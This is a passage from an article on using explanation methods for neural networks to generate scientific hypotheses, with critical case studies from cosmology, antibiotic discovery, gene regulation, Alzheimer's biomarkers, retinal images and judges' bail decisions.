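| LRP-ε | Underdense regions | −0.011 |
| Guided backpropagation | Dense peaks | 0.152 |
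| LRP-αβ | Dense peaks | 0.463 |
| Deconvnet | Checkerboard | −0.731 |
| Deep Taylor | Dense peaks | 0.882 |

Only the gradient and input times gradient passed the test, which required the correlation between a method's maps for the trained network and for one with random weights to be statistically indistinguishable from zero on three measures. LRP-ε failed only because a full map has 262,144 pixels, enough to make even a correlation of −0.011 significant. Deep Taylor's failure was more serious. Its maps for the two networks were almost the same, so it mostly reproduced the bright parts of the input.

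### What the two surviving methods found

On noiseless maps, regions with negative $\kappa$ held 86% of the attribution under the gradient method and 83% under input times gradient. (The group squared the scores before summing them so that positive and negative ones would not cancel.) With noise at the level of 30 galaxies per square arcminute, these shares fell to 13% and 2%. The attribution shifted toward dense regions, with pixels more than three standard deviations above zero holding 36% of it under the gradient method and 68% under input times gradient.

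The reversal makes physical sense. A void's density cannot fall below zero, so negative values of $\kappa$ stay close to zero, while a massive cluster can produce a large positive value. The group's figures imply that, after smoothing, the typical size of the lensing signal was about 0.012 and that of the noise about 0.015. Noise of that size hides the shallow structure inside voids but not a peak of 0.07.

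A cosmologist who had looked only at the Deep Taylor map for the noiseless network would naturally have concluded that the information is in the clusters. The next steps would have been to design statistics for dense peaks and perhaps to mask out the voids, which hold more than four-fifths of the attribution for this network. The analysis would also have focused on clusters, where simulations are least reliable because the behaviour of gas is hard to model. Voids are less affected by this problem, and they are sensitive to neutrino masses and to alternative theories of gravity.

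With noisy maps, the same cosmologist would have been right by luck, because a method that highlights peaks regardless of the model's weights is correct whenever peaks happen to matter. The method could not have revealed that noise changes whether they do.

### Criticism of the test

Passing the test does not show that a method is faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that a saliency map of pure random noise would score very well, because two such maps never resemble each other. Gradients of deep networks are also noisy, which may help them pass. The group, which includes developers of LRP and Deep Taylor, also compared methods by *occlusion*, blurring the regions that each method ranked highest and recording how far the prediction fell. By that measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the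 gradient and input-times-gradient, almost the reverse of the ranking from randomisation.

Their other main argument concerns networks with only the upper layers randomised. If the lower layers ignore part of the image, the upper layers can't respond to it, so a faithful explanation should give that part a low score both before and after randomisation, and the two explanations should be somewhat similar. This argument is weaker against the cosmology results, where the group randomised every layer and Deep Taylor still scored 0.882.

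The point about noise applies more directly, because it affects the two methods that passed. If the gradient's map were pure noise, the attribution would be spread evenly, and regions with negative $\kappa$ would receive a share equal to their area. That share is somewhat more than half, with or without shape noise, because the average $\kappa$ is near zero and a few very high values balance many slightly negative ones. The gradient gave these regions 86% in one case and 13% in the other, so its map does contain information about the network.

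Input times gradient deserves more caution. The correlation of −0.003 almost certainly comes from signed scores, because squared scores would have a factor of $\kappa^2$ in common and would tend to correlate even with random weights. The reported shares, however, use squared scores, and the $\kappa^2$ factor inflates the importance of extreme pixels. This probably explains why input times gradient gave dense regions 68% when the gradient gave them 36%. The gradient's figures are safer to quote.

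Other work has found the test sensitive to its setup. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) gave networks images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted that object and passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also depend on how one draws the random weights.

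Researchers still use the test, usually as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges the criticism. There is no agreed threshold for passing. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which proposes a new saliency method, counts a correlation of 0.278 with the fully randomised network as low enough, although LRP-ε failed in the cosmology study with −0.011. The test is better for ruling out methods like Deep Taylor, whose maps barely change here, than for ranking the rest.

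### Removing parts of the map and retraining

Two studies from 2025 address the question without attribution. They delete part of every map, train a new network on what is left, and measure how much accuracy drops. The knot project confirmed its three cusp quantities the same way. The method measures how much information a region contains, which is what a cosmologist usually wants to know. It does not show which region a network would use when given the whole map, because two regions may contain the same information.

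In *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe*, Lahiry, Bayer and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025) took noiseless maps of matter density, replaced every pixel above a chosen density with a random value, and retrained the networks. Networks that kept only the pixels below about half the average density estimated both parameters almost as well as networks with the full map. This supports the finding that, without noise, underdense regions are highly informative. However, the random patches still show where the clusters were, so a network could use their positions even without their densities.

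Removing the underdense regions instead worsened the network's predictions gradually. When everything below about five times the average density was removed, the share of the variation the network could account for fell from nearly 100% to about 80% for $\Omega_m$ and 60% for $\sigma_8$. Voids hold so much information partly because they are so big, since for the same number of remaining pixels, dense ones were at least as informative as underdense ones, and more informative for $\sigma_8$.

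Aymerich, Kacprzak and Refregier (2025), in *Interpretability of deep-learning methods applied to large-scale structure surveys*, split lensing maps with shape noise into regions of low, middle and high convergence, containing about 20%, 60% and 20% of the pixels. The middle range was the least informative on its own despite its size, which agrees with the gradient-based finding that extreme pixels matter most. A network given only the high-convergence regions and the power spectrum (the strength of the fluctuations at each scale) did as well as one given the complete map. This is encouraging for the older approach of combining peaks with the power spectrum.

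Aymerich and colleagues say that their results conflict with the earlier claim about voids in noiseless maps, but this is doubtful because they trained all their networks on noisy maps. For noisy maps, the two studies agree that dense regions matter a great deal. They could also train only one network for each deletion, so small differences between their results may be due to random variation in training. Other researchers have tried a self-attributing model on the same question, reading the contributions of voids and clusters from the prediction itself.

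## Biology and drug discovery: hypotheses taken to the laboratory

Biologists, unlike cosmologists, can change what they study. If an explanation highlights part of a molecule, a chemist can make or buy other molecules that contain the same part. If it highlights a few letters of DNA, a geneticist can edit those letters in living cells. One project on antibiotics and another on gene regulation ran experiments of this kind. A newer project on Alzheimer's disease has so far tested its hypothesis only on blood samples from a second group of people.

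### Finding the part of a molecule that is enough

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong and colleagues (2024) looked for new classes of antibiotics, because bacteria that resist one member of a class often resist the others. They measured how 39,312 compounds affected the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections, and how toxic the compounds were to human cells. They then trained *graph neural networks* on the results. Such a network treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. It gives each atom a list of numbers, repeatedly updates each list using those of neighbouring atoms, and combines the lists into one prediction, here the probability that the molecule stops bacterial growth.

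The group ran the networks on 12,076,365 further compounds and kept those with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity. To explain a high score, they searched for a *rationale*, a small connected piece of the molecule that gets a high score by itself, instead of giving every atom an attribution.

The number of connected pieces grows very quickly with the size of the molecule, so trying them all takes too long. The group instead used *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play Go, which searches mostly among the options that look promising. Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020) had adapted it to molecules in *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures*.

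1. Start with the whole molecule.
2. List the possible deletions. Each one removes a bond or ring at the edge, so that what remains is still in one piece.
3. Run the trained network on each fragment that a deletion would leave.
4. Choose a deletion using the rule below, and repeat from step 2 until the fragment is down to a set size.
5. Take the network's score for this final fragment and credit it to every deletion on the path that led there.
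6. Go back to the whole molecule and repeat many times. Of the fragments that are small enough and still score above a chosen threshold, keep the smallest.

In step 4, the search picks the deletion $a$ from the current fragment $s$ that has the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,R(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average final score of earlier paths that used this deletion, $R$ is the network's score for the fragment immediately after the deletion, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The sum runs over all deletions available from $s$. The first term favours deletions that have worked well, and the second favours deletions that the search has rarely tried.

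For example, take an imaginary molecule made of five pieces in a row, A–B–C–D–E. The threshold is 0.5 and the search stops at three pieces. Suppose the network gives these scores:

| Fragment | Predicted activity |
| --- | --- |
| A–B–C–D–E | 0.80 |
| B–C–D–E | 0.78 |
| A–B–C–D | 0.45 |
| C–D–E | 0.75 |
| B–C–D | 0.35 |
| A–B–C | 0.20 |

Suppose the search has removed A eight times, with an average final score of 0.75, and E once, with a final score of 0.35. With $c = 1$, the rule gives 0.75 + 0.78 × 3/9 = 1.01 for A and 0.35 + 0.45 × 3/2 ≈ 1.03 for E, so the search removes E again. If the result is again 0.35, E's value drops to about 0.82 and the search goes back to removing A. The search ends with C–D–E as the rationale.

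Unlike a Shapley value, a rationale identifies a part of the molecule that is *sufficient* for a high prediction, and there may be more than one. If a molecule contained two unrelated groups of atoms and the network responded to either, each would be a rationale, and removing just one would barely change the prediction. Scoring a fragment alone also raises the problem of what "absent" means. The network learned from whole compounds, and a bare fragment may be unlike any of them, so its score can be an extrapolation.

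### What the rationales added

Wong and colleagues tested 283 of the compounds in the laboratory. Those active against *S. aureus* were concentrated in the groups that shared a rationale. One such group worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and the bacteria did not readily develop resistance to these compounds. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, treatment cut the number of bacteria roughly tenfold.

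The laboratory results are evidence about the compounds regardless of how the group found them. They are less clear evidence about the explanations. The concentration of active compounds suggests that a shared rationale helps identify which high-scoring compounds to buy. But chemically similar molecules tend to have similar effects, so grouping the same high scorers by ordinary structural similarity might also have produced groups rich in active compounds. To credit the rationales specifically, one would want evidence that they identify active compounds better than structural similarity does.

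The rationales have a clearer advantage in the kind of hypothesis they produce. Unlike a prediction about one molecule, a rationale suggests that a whole family will work. Chemists can test that by buying several members of the family, and they get a core to build on. The rationale doesn't explain how the molecules kill bacteria. The explanation came from experiments, and MIT News quotes Wong as saying there is "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, the difference in charge and acidity across a bacterium's membrane that the cell uses to make its energy-carrying molecule, ATP.

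Halicin, an earlier antibiotic candidate from the same laboratory, was found without an explanation step. Stokes and colleagues trained a network on growth measurements for 2,335 molecules tested against the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. According to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*, they chose candidates by predicted score, chemical structure and availability. One was a known compound that inhibits a human enzyme. The team renamed it halicin, and it cleared infections in mice, including one with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists all the usual drugs. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* reports that a screen of 107 million further compounds yielded eight more antibacterials unlike known antibiotics, two of them potent against a broad range of bacteria.

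Halicin appears to work like the MRSA compounds, by disrupting the difference in acidity across the membrane. (It also worked in mice against *Clostridium difficile*, which is Gram-positive, so MIT News overstates its specificity in calling it specific to Gram-negative bacteria, those with thin cell walls.) So researchers can find an unusual antibiotic and work out its mechanism without asking which atoms drove the prediction.

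An explanation might have helped in judging how new halicin was. Its overall structure is unlike that of known antibiotics, but *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that two of them, nitrofurantoin and metronidazole, also have a nitro group on a five-membered ring. A whole-molecule similarity measure can miss a small shared group like this. A rationale would have shown whether that group was enough for the network to predict activity. If it was, the network might have been applying a familiar pattern to an unfamiliar molecule, which would be useful to know even though halicin works either way.

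Published successes also make such searches seem to work more often than they do. Sardar, Dash and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* that researchers rarely publish computer-designed candidates that prove inactive. Researchers probably also rarely publish rationales that led nowhere, so nobody can work out from the literature how often a highlighted substructure matters.

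### When highlighted atoms do not cause the activity

Jürgen Bajorath, a computational chemist, warned in 2025 against assuming that the features important to a model's prediction cause a compound's activity. He describes current models as "purely statistical and correlative in nature" (University of Bonn, *AI in the natural sciences*, 2025). They pick up anything that distinguishes active from inactive compounds, whether or not it is chemically relevant. He compares them to a model that recognises cars by their roof antennas. People know that an antenna doesn't make something a car, but a chemist looking at an unfamiliar pattern of atoms may not know whether it affects the compound's activity.

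In real collections of compounds, an explanation can easily be faithful to the network yet highlight atoms that do nothing to bacteria. Chemists usually make molecules in series, by attaching different groups to a common core. If one series contains many active compounds because of a particular attached group, the core will also predict activity in the data. A network could rely on the core, and a faithful explanation would then highlight it. Features can also predict well because of how researchers set up an experiment, as critics argued about a disputed model of C–N coupling, a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen.

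Bajorath points out that a suggested molecule may have the desired activity for reasons quite different from the ones chemists would expect. Showing that the molecule works therefore confirms the prediction but not the explanation.

He advises chemists to check first whether the highlighted group of atoms could plausibly cause the effect, given what they know of chemistry. If it could, they should synthesise and test the suggested molecule along with others that contain the same motif. Comparisons with molecules that lack the motif are just as informative. In the example of the common core, a chemist would keep the core and swap the attached group, then keep the group and change the core. If activity disappears only when the group changes, the explanation highlighted the wrong part of the molecule. These comparisons need careful interpretation, since replacing a few atoms can also alter a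 molecule's solubility or its ability to enter a cell.

Laboratory work is slow and expensive, so researchers first check whether a hypothesis is plausible. This check favours ideas that fit what chemists already believe, and a really new mechanism might look implausible at first.

### Reading DNA one base at a time

Every cell in a body has nearly the same DNA, but different cells use different genes. Proteins called *transcription factors* help to control this by attaching to DNA near a gene and raising or lowering its activity. Each recognises a short sequence of bases (the letters A, C, G and T) called its *motif*. Most copies of a motif in the genome have no protein attached, so the surrounding sequence must also affect where the proteins attach. Biologists had long suspected that the spacing between motifs played a part, but had found few general rules.

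Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, looked for such rules with a network called BPNet. They studied the transcription factors Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 in mouse embryonic stem cells. Their experiment, ChIP-nexus, uses an enzyme that digests DNA until it reaches an attached protein. Sequencing the remaining pieces shows where the enzyme stopped, which locates the protein to within about a base.

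BPNet takes a stretch of 1,000 bases and predicts how these stopping points are distributed along it. The group used 147,974 bound regions and held out three chromosomes for testing. On those chromosomes, BPNet predicted the positions of strong signal about as well as one run of the experiment predicts another. It was much worse at predicting the total amount of binding in a region, with a correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.94 between repeated experiments. The spacing analysis depends on where along a region the proteins sit, which BPNet predicts well.

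To get an attribution for every base, the group used DeepLIFT. This method compares a sequence $x$ with a neutral reference $r$ and splits the difference in the output among the bases, so that

$$f(x) - f(r) = \sum_i c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution of base $i$. The scores add up to a difference in predictions, as Shapley values do, but DeepLIFT obtains them in one backward pass through the network.

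For each protein, BPNet outputs a profile with one value for each of 1,000 positions on each of the two DNA strands. The group combined each base's contributions to these 2,000 values into a single score, giving more weight to positions where BPNet predicted more binding. For example, a base that contributes 2 to a position with predicted probability 0.9 and −1 to a position with probability 0.1 has a combined score of 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7.

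The group used an all-zero input as the reference because it gave the scores that agreed best with a slower method, in which they mutated bases one at a time and reran the network. This comparison checks only whether the scores are faithful to BPNet, because neither method involves an experiment on cells.

### From scores to motifs

High scores in one sequence don't establish a general pattern, so a second program, TF-MoDISco, looks for patterns across the whole genome. It cuts out short stretches with high contributions, lines them up and groups the similar ones. For each group, it then averages the contribution of each base at each position.

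Traditional motif-finding programs instead look for sequences that occur more often than expected. This matters because genomes contain many *retrotransposons*, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves to many places. Copies of the same retrotransposon have almost the same sequence, so the whole stretch looks like a common pattern even if proteins attach to only a small part of it. Of the 51 patterns that TF-MoDISco found, 18 were unusually long, and most of these overlapped known repeats. The contribution scores showed which short part of each predicted binding.

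Retrotransposons also produce false spacing rules. When Avsec and colleagues listed the most common distances between pairs of motifs, 83% of the top 1% came from one type of retrotransposon. These distances are common because the retrotransposon carried both motifs along each time it copied itself. Someone who only counted distances might conclude that the two proteins need their motifs exactly that far apart, a spurious finding that post-hoc explanation helped researchers avoid.

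The group also checked the motifs against data from another laboratory, which had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and recorded which parts of the genome became less accessible. BPNet's highest-ranked copies of the relevant motifs matched those regions better than the copies ranked highest by two standard motif-finding programs. This is good evidence that the scores track something in the cell, because neither the network nor the explanation method had used those measurements.

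### The spacing rule and the genome edits

The most surprising pattern was around the Nanog motif, where the contribution scores rose and fell about every 10.5 bases, the length of one full turn of the DNA helix. Sites separated by a whole number of turns are on the same side of the molecule, so the pattern suggested that Nanog binds more strongly when other helpful motifs are on the same side as its own.

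Avsec and colleagues then put a Nanog motif into random DNA and recorded the height $h_A$ of the network's predicted binding peak. They added a second motif at many different distances $d$ from the first and recorded the new height $h_{AB}$ each time. The ratio $h_{AB}/h_A$ measures how much the second motif increases predicted binding at the first. When the second motif was also Nanog, the ratio rose and fell with $d$ in step with the turns of the DNA helix. A Sox2 motif had a similar effect on Nanog, especially within 35 bases, but a Nanog motif did not increase predicted Sox2 binding. Five networks trained on different subsets of the data gave the same patterns, so the result did not depend on a single training run.

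The researchers also found the 10.5-base pattern in the distances between Nanog motifs in the genome. This check is partly circular, since they had used BPNet's contribution scores to decide which stretches counted as motifs. If BPNet gives higher scores to motifs at the preferred spacing, those motifs are more likely to be included. The binding measurements are better evidence because, although BPNet was used to choose the motif pairs, it had no influence on the measured signal. Among nearly 9,000 pairs of Nanog motifs, the measured Nanog signal was on average higher at the preferred distances.

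Finally, the group used CRISPR to edit a region on chromosome 10 in living cells. The region contained a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif, and they changed two bases in one motif or the other. They grew three independent cell lines for each mutation and measured binding again.

| Edit | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sox2 motif changed | Lost at the motif | Almost gone near the edit, and reduced at the Nanog motif |
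| Nanog motif changed | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, and reduced around it |

BPNet had predicted these results, including the one-way dependence of Nanog on Sox2. The prediction was risky, because Nanog binding could easily have survived the change to the Sox2 motif. The two-base edits also establish causation at this site, since the researchers changed nothing else about the cells.

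The edits are a less direct test of the 10.5-base rule because neither changed the distance between two motifs. Removing the Nanog motif weakened the regularly spaced Nanog binding around it, as BPNet had predicted, but this mainly shows that the nearby sites depend on one another. A more direct test would insert about five bases between two motifs, which turns one to the opposite side of the helix, and then insert about ten, which brings it back. If the rule is right, the smaller insertion should weaken binding more. The edits also covered only one region of the genome.

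The reason for the pattern is also unresolved. Avsec and colleagues suggest that Nanog may touch other proteins on the same side of the DNA. Or it may prefer the exposed face of DNA wrapped around *nucleosomes*, the protein spools that package it. Both would produce a rhythm of about 10.5 bases, so the attribution is consistent with either explanation.

Biologists now use this combination of methods routinely. *JASPAR 2026*, the latest release of a large database of binding motifs, includes motifs for 240 human transcription factors that were derived by training BPNet models and applying DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. The curators accepted a motif only if test-tube experiments supported it, which is a sensible precaution because testing every entry by genome editing isn't feasible.

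Attributions for related models have also highlighted artefacts of the experimental method. *ChromBPNet* (2025) applies a similar network to experiments that use an enzyme, DNase-I, to find accessible stretches of DNA. The enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others. Without a correction, the contribution scores highlighted the sequences it cuts most readily, a real pattern in the data but one unrelated to how cells control their genes. The researchers already knew about this bias, so they could model it separately. When they did, the misleading scores disappeared, leaving the motifs of two transcription factors in their example.

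### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

While BPNet learned one task from one kind of experiment, a biological *foundation model* learns from a very large, general dataset, and researchers then adapt it to particular tasks. Pleiades, built by the company Prima Mente, has 7 billion parameters and learned from human DNA sequences and their *methylation*, small chemical tags that affect how cells use genes. Some of the DNA was cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from such fragments in blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

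The interpretability company Goodfire then tried to find out what the predictions depended on, and described the work in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026. Pleiades represents each fragment as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Goodfire therefore trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers also call these patterns "features", although they are inside the model and are not inputs to it.

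The team then used gradients to score how much each pattern contributed to the disease prediction. Nine accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to contribute most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. Researchers already study fragment length to detect cancer early, but Goodfire found no systematic work on it for Alzheimer's.

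To test the idea, the team built a simple model without Pleiades, using only fragment lengths. They computed seven measures, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. They kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that were chosen most consistently when they resampled the 81 people, and fitted a logistic regression. They tested it on 25 people from another study, and did the same with two older kinds of measurement.

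The results below are AUROC values. An AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
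| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies just above 0.5, which is some evidence that it predicts the disease in people the model had never seen. Goodfire also concludes that fragment length generalizes to new groups better than the other measurements. The evidence for this is weaker, because the intervals overlap heavily and 25 people are too few to rank the methods with confidence.

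The second group came from a different study, with differences in age, method of diagnosis and possibly sample handling, so a pattern that existed only because of the first study's procedures would probably have failed there. But a confounder present in both studies could survive. For example, blood cells that break open in a sample tube release long pieces of DNA, so fragment lengths depend partly on how long the blood waits before processing. If patients' samples tended to wait longer than those of healthy volunteers in both studies, fragment length would predict the diagnosis without reflecting anything about the brain. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track either real disease or an artefact of data collection.

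Goodfire also tried the final model on a Parkinson's dataset, where its AUROC was 0.51. The company suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's and could help doctors tell the two diseases apart. However, a model that failed to generalize to another laboratory's samples would also score about 0.5. Testing Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients from the same study, with samples handled the same way, would distinguish between these explanations.

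As with the knots, the project may not have needed the large model. Length is one of the most obvious properties of a DNA fragment, and cancer researchers were already using it. Someone could have compared the three kinds of measurement directly, with the same logistic regressions and no sparse autoencoder. Goodfire presents the method only as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, and here it did move an overlooked candidate ahead of the one the researchers had expected. Studies in larger groups of patients are under way.

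## Retinas and faces: from a highlighted region to a named property

Fragment length and the Nanog motif already had names when researchers found that a model relied on them. The features of a photograph of an eye are pixels, so a saliency map shows where the high scores are but not which property mattered there. The reader has to work out whether it was colour, width, texture or shape.

Suppose one model adds the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, $f = p + q$, and another subtracts one from the other, $g = p - q$. The first measures how bright a spot is and the second responds to an edge, but the absolute gradient is (1, 1) for both, so their saliency maps are identical. Signed gradients would distinguish these two models, but in a real network the signs vary across thousands of pixels and from one image to the next.

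Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, use the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. A map might highlight the whiskers, but it would not show whether longer, shorter or less even whiskers would make the cat look more like a dog.

### Reading a map with an answer in mind

People tend to fill this gap with what they already believe. *Leveraging large scale deep learning models for diagnosis and visual outcome prediction* (2026) applied networks to photographs of eyes with retinitis pigmentosa, a disease that damages the retina. The map for diagnosis highlighted the pigmented areas that doctors look for, and the paper credits the model with capturing the disease. The map for predicting eyesight highlighted the macula, the central area that gives sharp vision. The paper treats this as a source of "novel insights", although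 it also points out that eyesight depends heavily on the macula. When maps are read this way, it is hard to imagine one that would count against the model.

*AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, a 2026 review, recommends heat maps for checking that a model attends to "biologically plausible structures" and not to artefacts. This check will catch a model that relies on the edge of the image. But it might also reject a model that had found a real, unknown sign of disease, and it could pass one that relied on the tint of a particular hospital's camera if the tint showed up along the blood vessels.

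Doctors can also believe a plausible but false explanation for a long time. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives the example of radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false.

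### Men's and women's retinas

Neural networks can identify a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which ophthalmologists cannot do. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot et al., 2021) reports a model trained on 84,743 photographs that reached an AUROC of 0.93. The prediction has little clinical use because a patient's sex is already in the medical record. It is a good test case for post-hoc explanation because experts had no ready answer to read into the highlighted regions.

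Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), set out to name the differences between male and female retinas. They used 4,746 photographs to train and test a network, leaving out diseased eyes so that it could not rely on diseases more common in one sex. Its AUROC was 0.66 on test images from a public dataset and 0.73 on images from a Vancouver hospital. Both are far below the 0.97 they cite for a network trained on about 1.8 million images.

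Their saliency maps highlighted the blood vessels, the *optic disc* (the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and, to some extent, the centre of the macula. There is some reason to doubt these maps. The method, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies a coarse map of location by the output of guided backpropagation, which barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised their networks. Vessels and the rim of the disc are also the sharpest edges in a retinal photograph, so an edge detector would highlight them too.

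The maps gave only locations, so to find properties the group used software to alter photographs in ways that raised the network's score for "male" or "female". Raising the "male" score produced thick tubes resembling vessels and gave the disc more contrast and a sharper edge, while raising the "female" score made the disc fade. The group drew two themes from these changes, that men have more prominent vessels and a more prominent disc, and turned them into 14 hypotheses that could be tested with computer measurements, such as "the vessels have more branches in men" and "the area around the disc is darker in men".

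They measured all 14 properties in 100 new photographs, then measured nine of them in another 400. The effect sizes below are differences between the male and female averages, in standard deviations.

| Property | Effect size, 100 images | Effect size, 400 images | Adjusted p-value, 400 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of vessel junctions and endpoints | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
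| Brightness around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Area of the disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.177 |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter nearest the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.404 |
| Size of the vessel-free zone in the macula | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.416 |
| Vessel coverage, whole image | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.416 |

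Five of the nine hypotheses remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the sexes do not differ, and with nine tests some small p-values are likely by chance. The group therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which multiplies the smallest of the nine p-values by 9/1, the second smallest by 9/2, and so on. Accepting results below 0.05 then limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5%. The fifth smallest p-value was about 0.027, which the correction raised to 0.027 × 9/5 ≈ 0.048.

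Every effect shrank in the larger sample, and two of the four failures were slightly reversed. This is expected when results are selected from a small sample because they look large. Someone who had stopped after 100 images would have reported that men have clearly larger optic discs.

The weaker of the surviving properties could easily have failed too. The p-values match one-sided tests, which are defensible because the group named a direction for each hypothesis beforehand, but two-sided tests would double them and leave only three below 0.05. The patient counts also imply that many people contributed both eyes, and because a person's two eyes resemble each other, the 400 images hold less information than the tests assume. Four of the five surviving properties describe the vessels in overlapping ways, so the result is closer to two findings than to five.

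To test whether people could use these differences, the group trained 26 ophthalmologists for about 15 minutes. The ophthalmologists picked the man's eye from a pair 51.6% of the time before training, no better than guessing, and 65.9% afterwards. Another 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs did equally well. Their accuracy is comparable to the network's AUROC, which also measures how often it ranks such a pair correctly. But the training included 50 practice pairs with feedback, so people may have learned differences that nobody had described. A control group given feedback without the descriptions would have shown how much the named properties contributed.

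Delavari and colleagues call the step from pictures to hypotheses subjective, but defend it by arguing that all science begins with someone noticing things. They also acknowledge that this step missed the macula as a theme, although earlier research had pointed to it. One of their hypotheses did concern vessel coverage in the macula, with a p-value of 0.028 in the first 100 images, but it is not among the nine they retested.

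The network may not have been needed to find differences of this kind. The group cites an earlier study that measured about 40 properties chosen from clinical knowledge, found several sex differences and combined them into a classifier with 77.9% accuracy. That study did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the differences it found may be false.

### Two studies of diabetic eyes

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called *diabetic retinopathy*. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) also applied Guided Grad-CAM, to networks that predicted the sex of patients with this disease. The maps mostly highlighted the macula in women's eyes and the optic disc and outer vessels in men's. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes-related blindness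 risk prevention* (2026) links the work to possible sex-specific diagnostics.

The maps are weak evidence that the disease itself differs between the sexes, because the networks could have predicted sex from differences unrelated to diabetes. The 2023 paper mentions a study that was not about diabetic retinopathy, in which a model showed much the same split, with most of the evidence for "male" in the disc and for "female" in the macula. To test whether the disease differs, researchers would have to name a property, such as the number of small haemorrhages in the macula, and compare the sex difference in diabetic eyes with the one in healthy eyes.

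In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Exploration of Clinically Significant Diabetic Retinal Neurodegeneration*, Yoshida, Murakami and colleagues relied on specialists to name the property in the highlighted regions. They used explainable AI to screen cross-sectional scans of 397 eyes, and retinal specialists then evaluated 244 fellow eyes. Specialists can describe what they see far more precisely than a map can show it, but they also have the strongest expectations about what they will find.

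### Judges and mug shots

Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. Judges must by law consider the risk that the person will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict these decisions from 22,696 mug shots taken in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and tested it on 9,604 others.

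The network had an AUROC of 0.625 using the photograph alone. Combining the network with a model that used the charge, criminal record, age and gender gave 0.780. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the face accounts for 0.125/0.280, or about 45%, of the predictive signal by this measure, and about 27% by another. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points. These figures describe how judges behave and are not evidence that a face reveals whether someone is dangerous.

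Known factors explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. These included gender, age, race, skin tone, ratings of traits such as trustworthiness, and people's guesses about whom a judge would jail. Something else in the photographs affected the predictions, and the obvious next step was a saliency map.

Ludwig and Mullainathan first tried a saliency map on age, a property that everybody understands. They trained a network to predict age from the same photographs, and the map highlighted almost the whole face. It may well have been faithful, since age shows in skin, hair and shape all at once, but nobody could have worked out from it that the network was predicting age.

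### Changing the face to change the prediction

They instead generated *counterfactual images*, which show how a face would have to change for the prediction to change. Adjusting a photograph's pixels directly to raise the prediction soon produces an image that no longer looks like a face, because most combinations of pixels are not faces.

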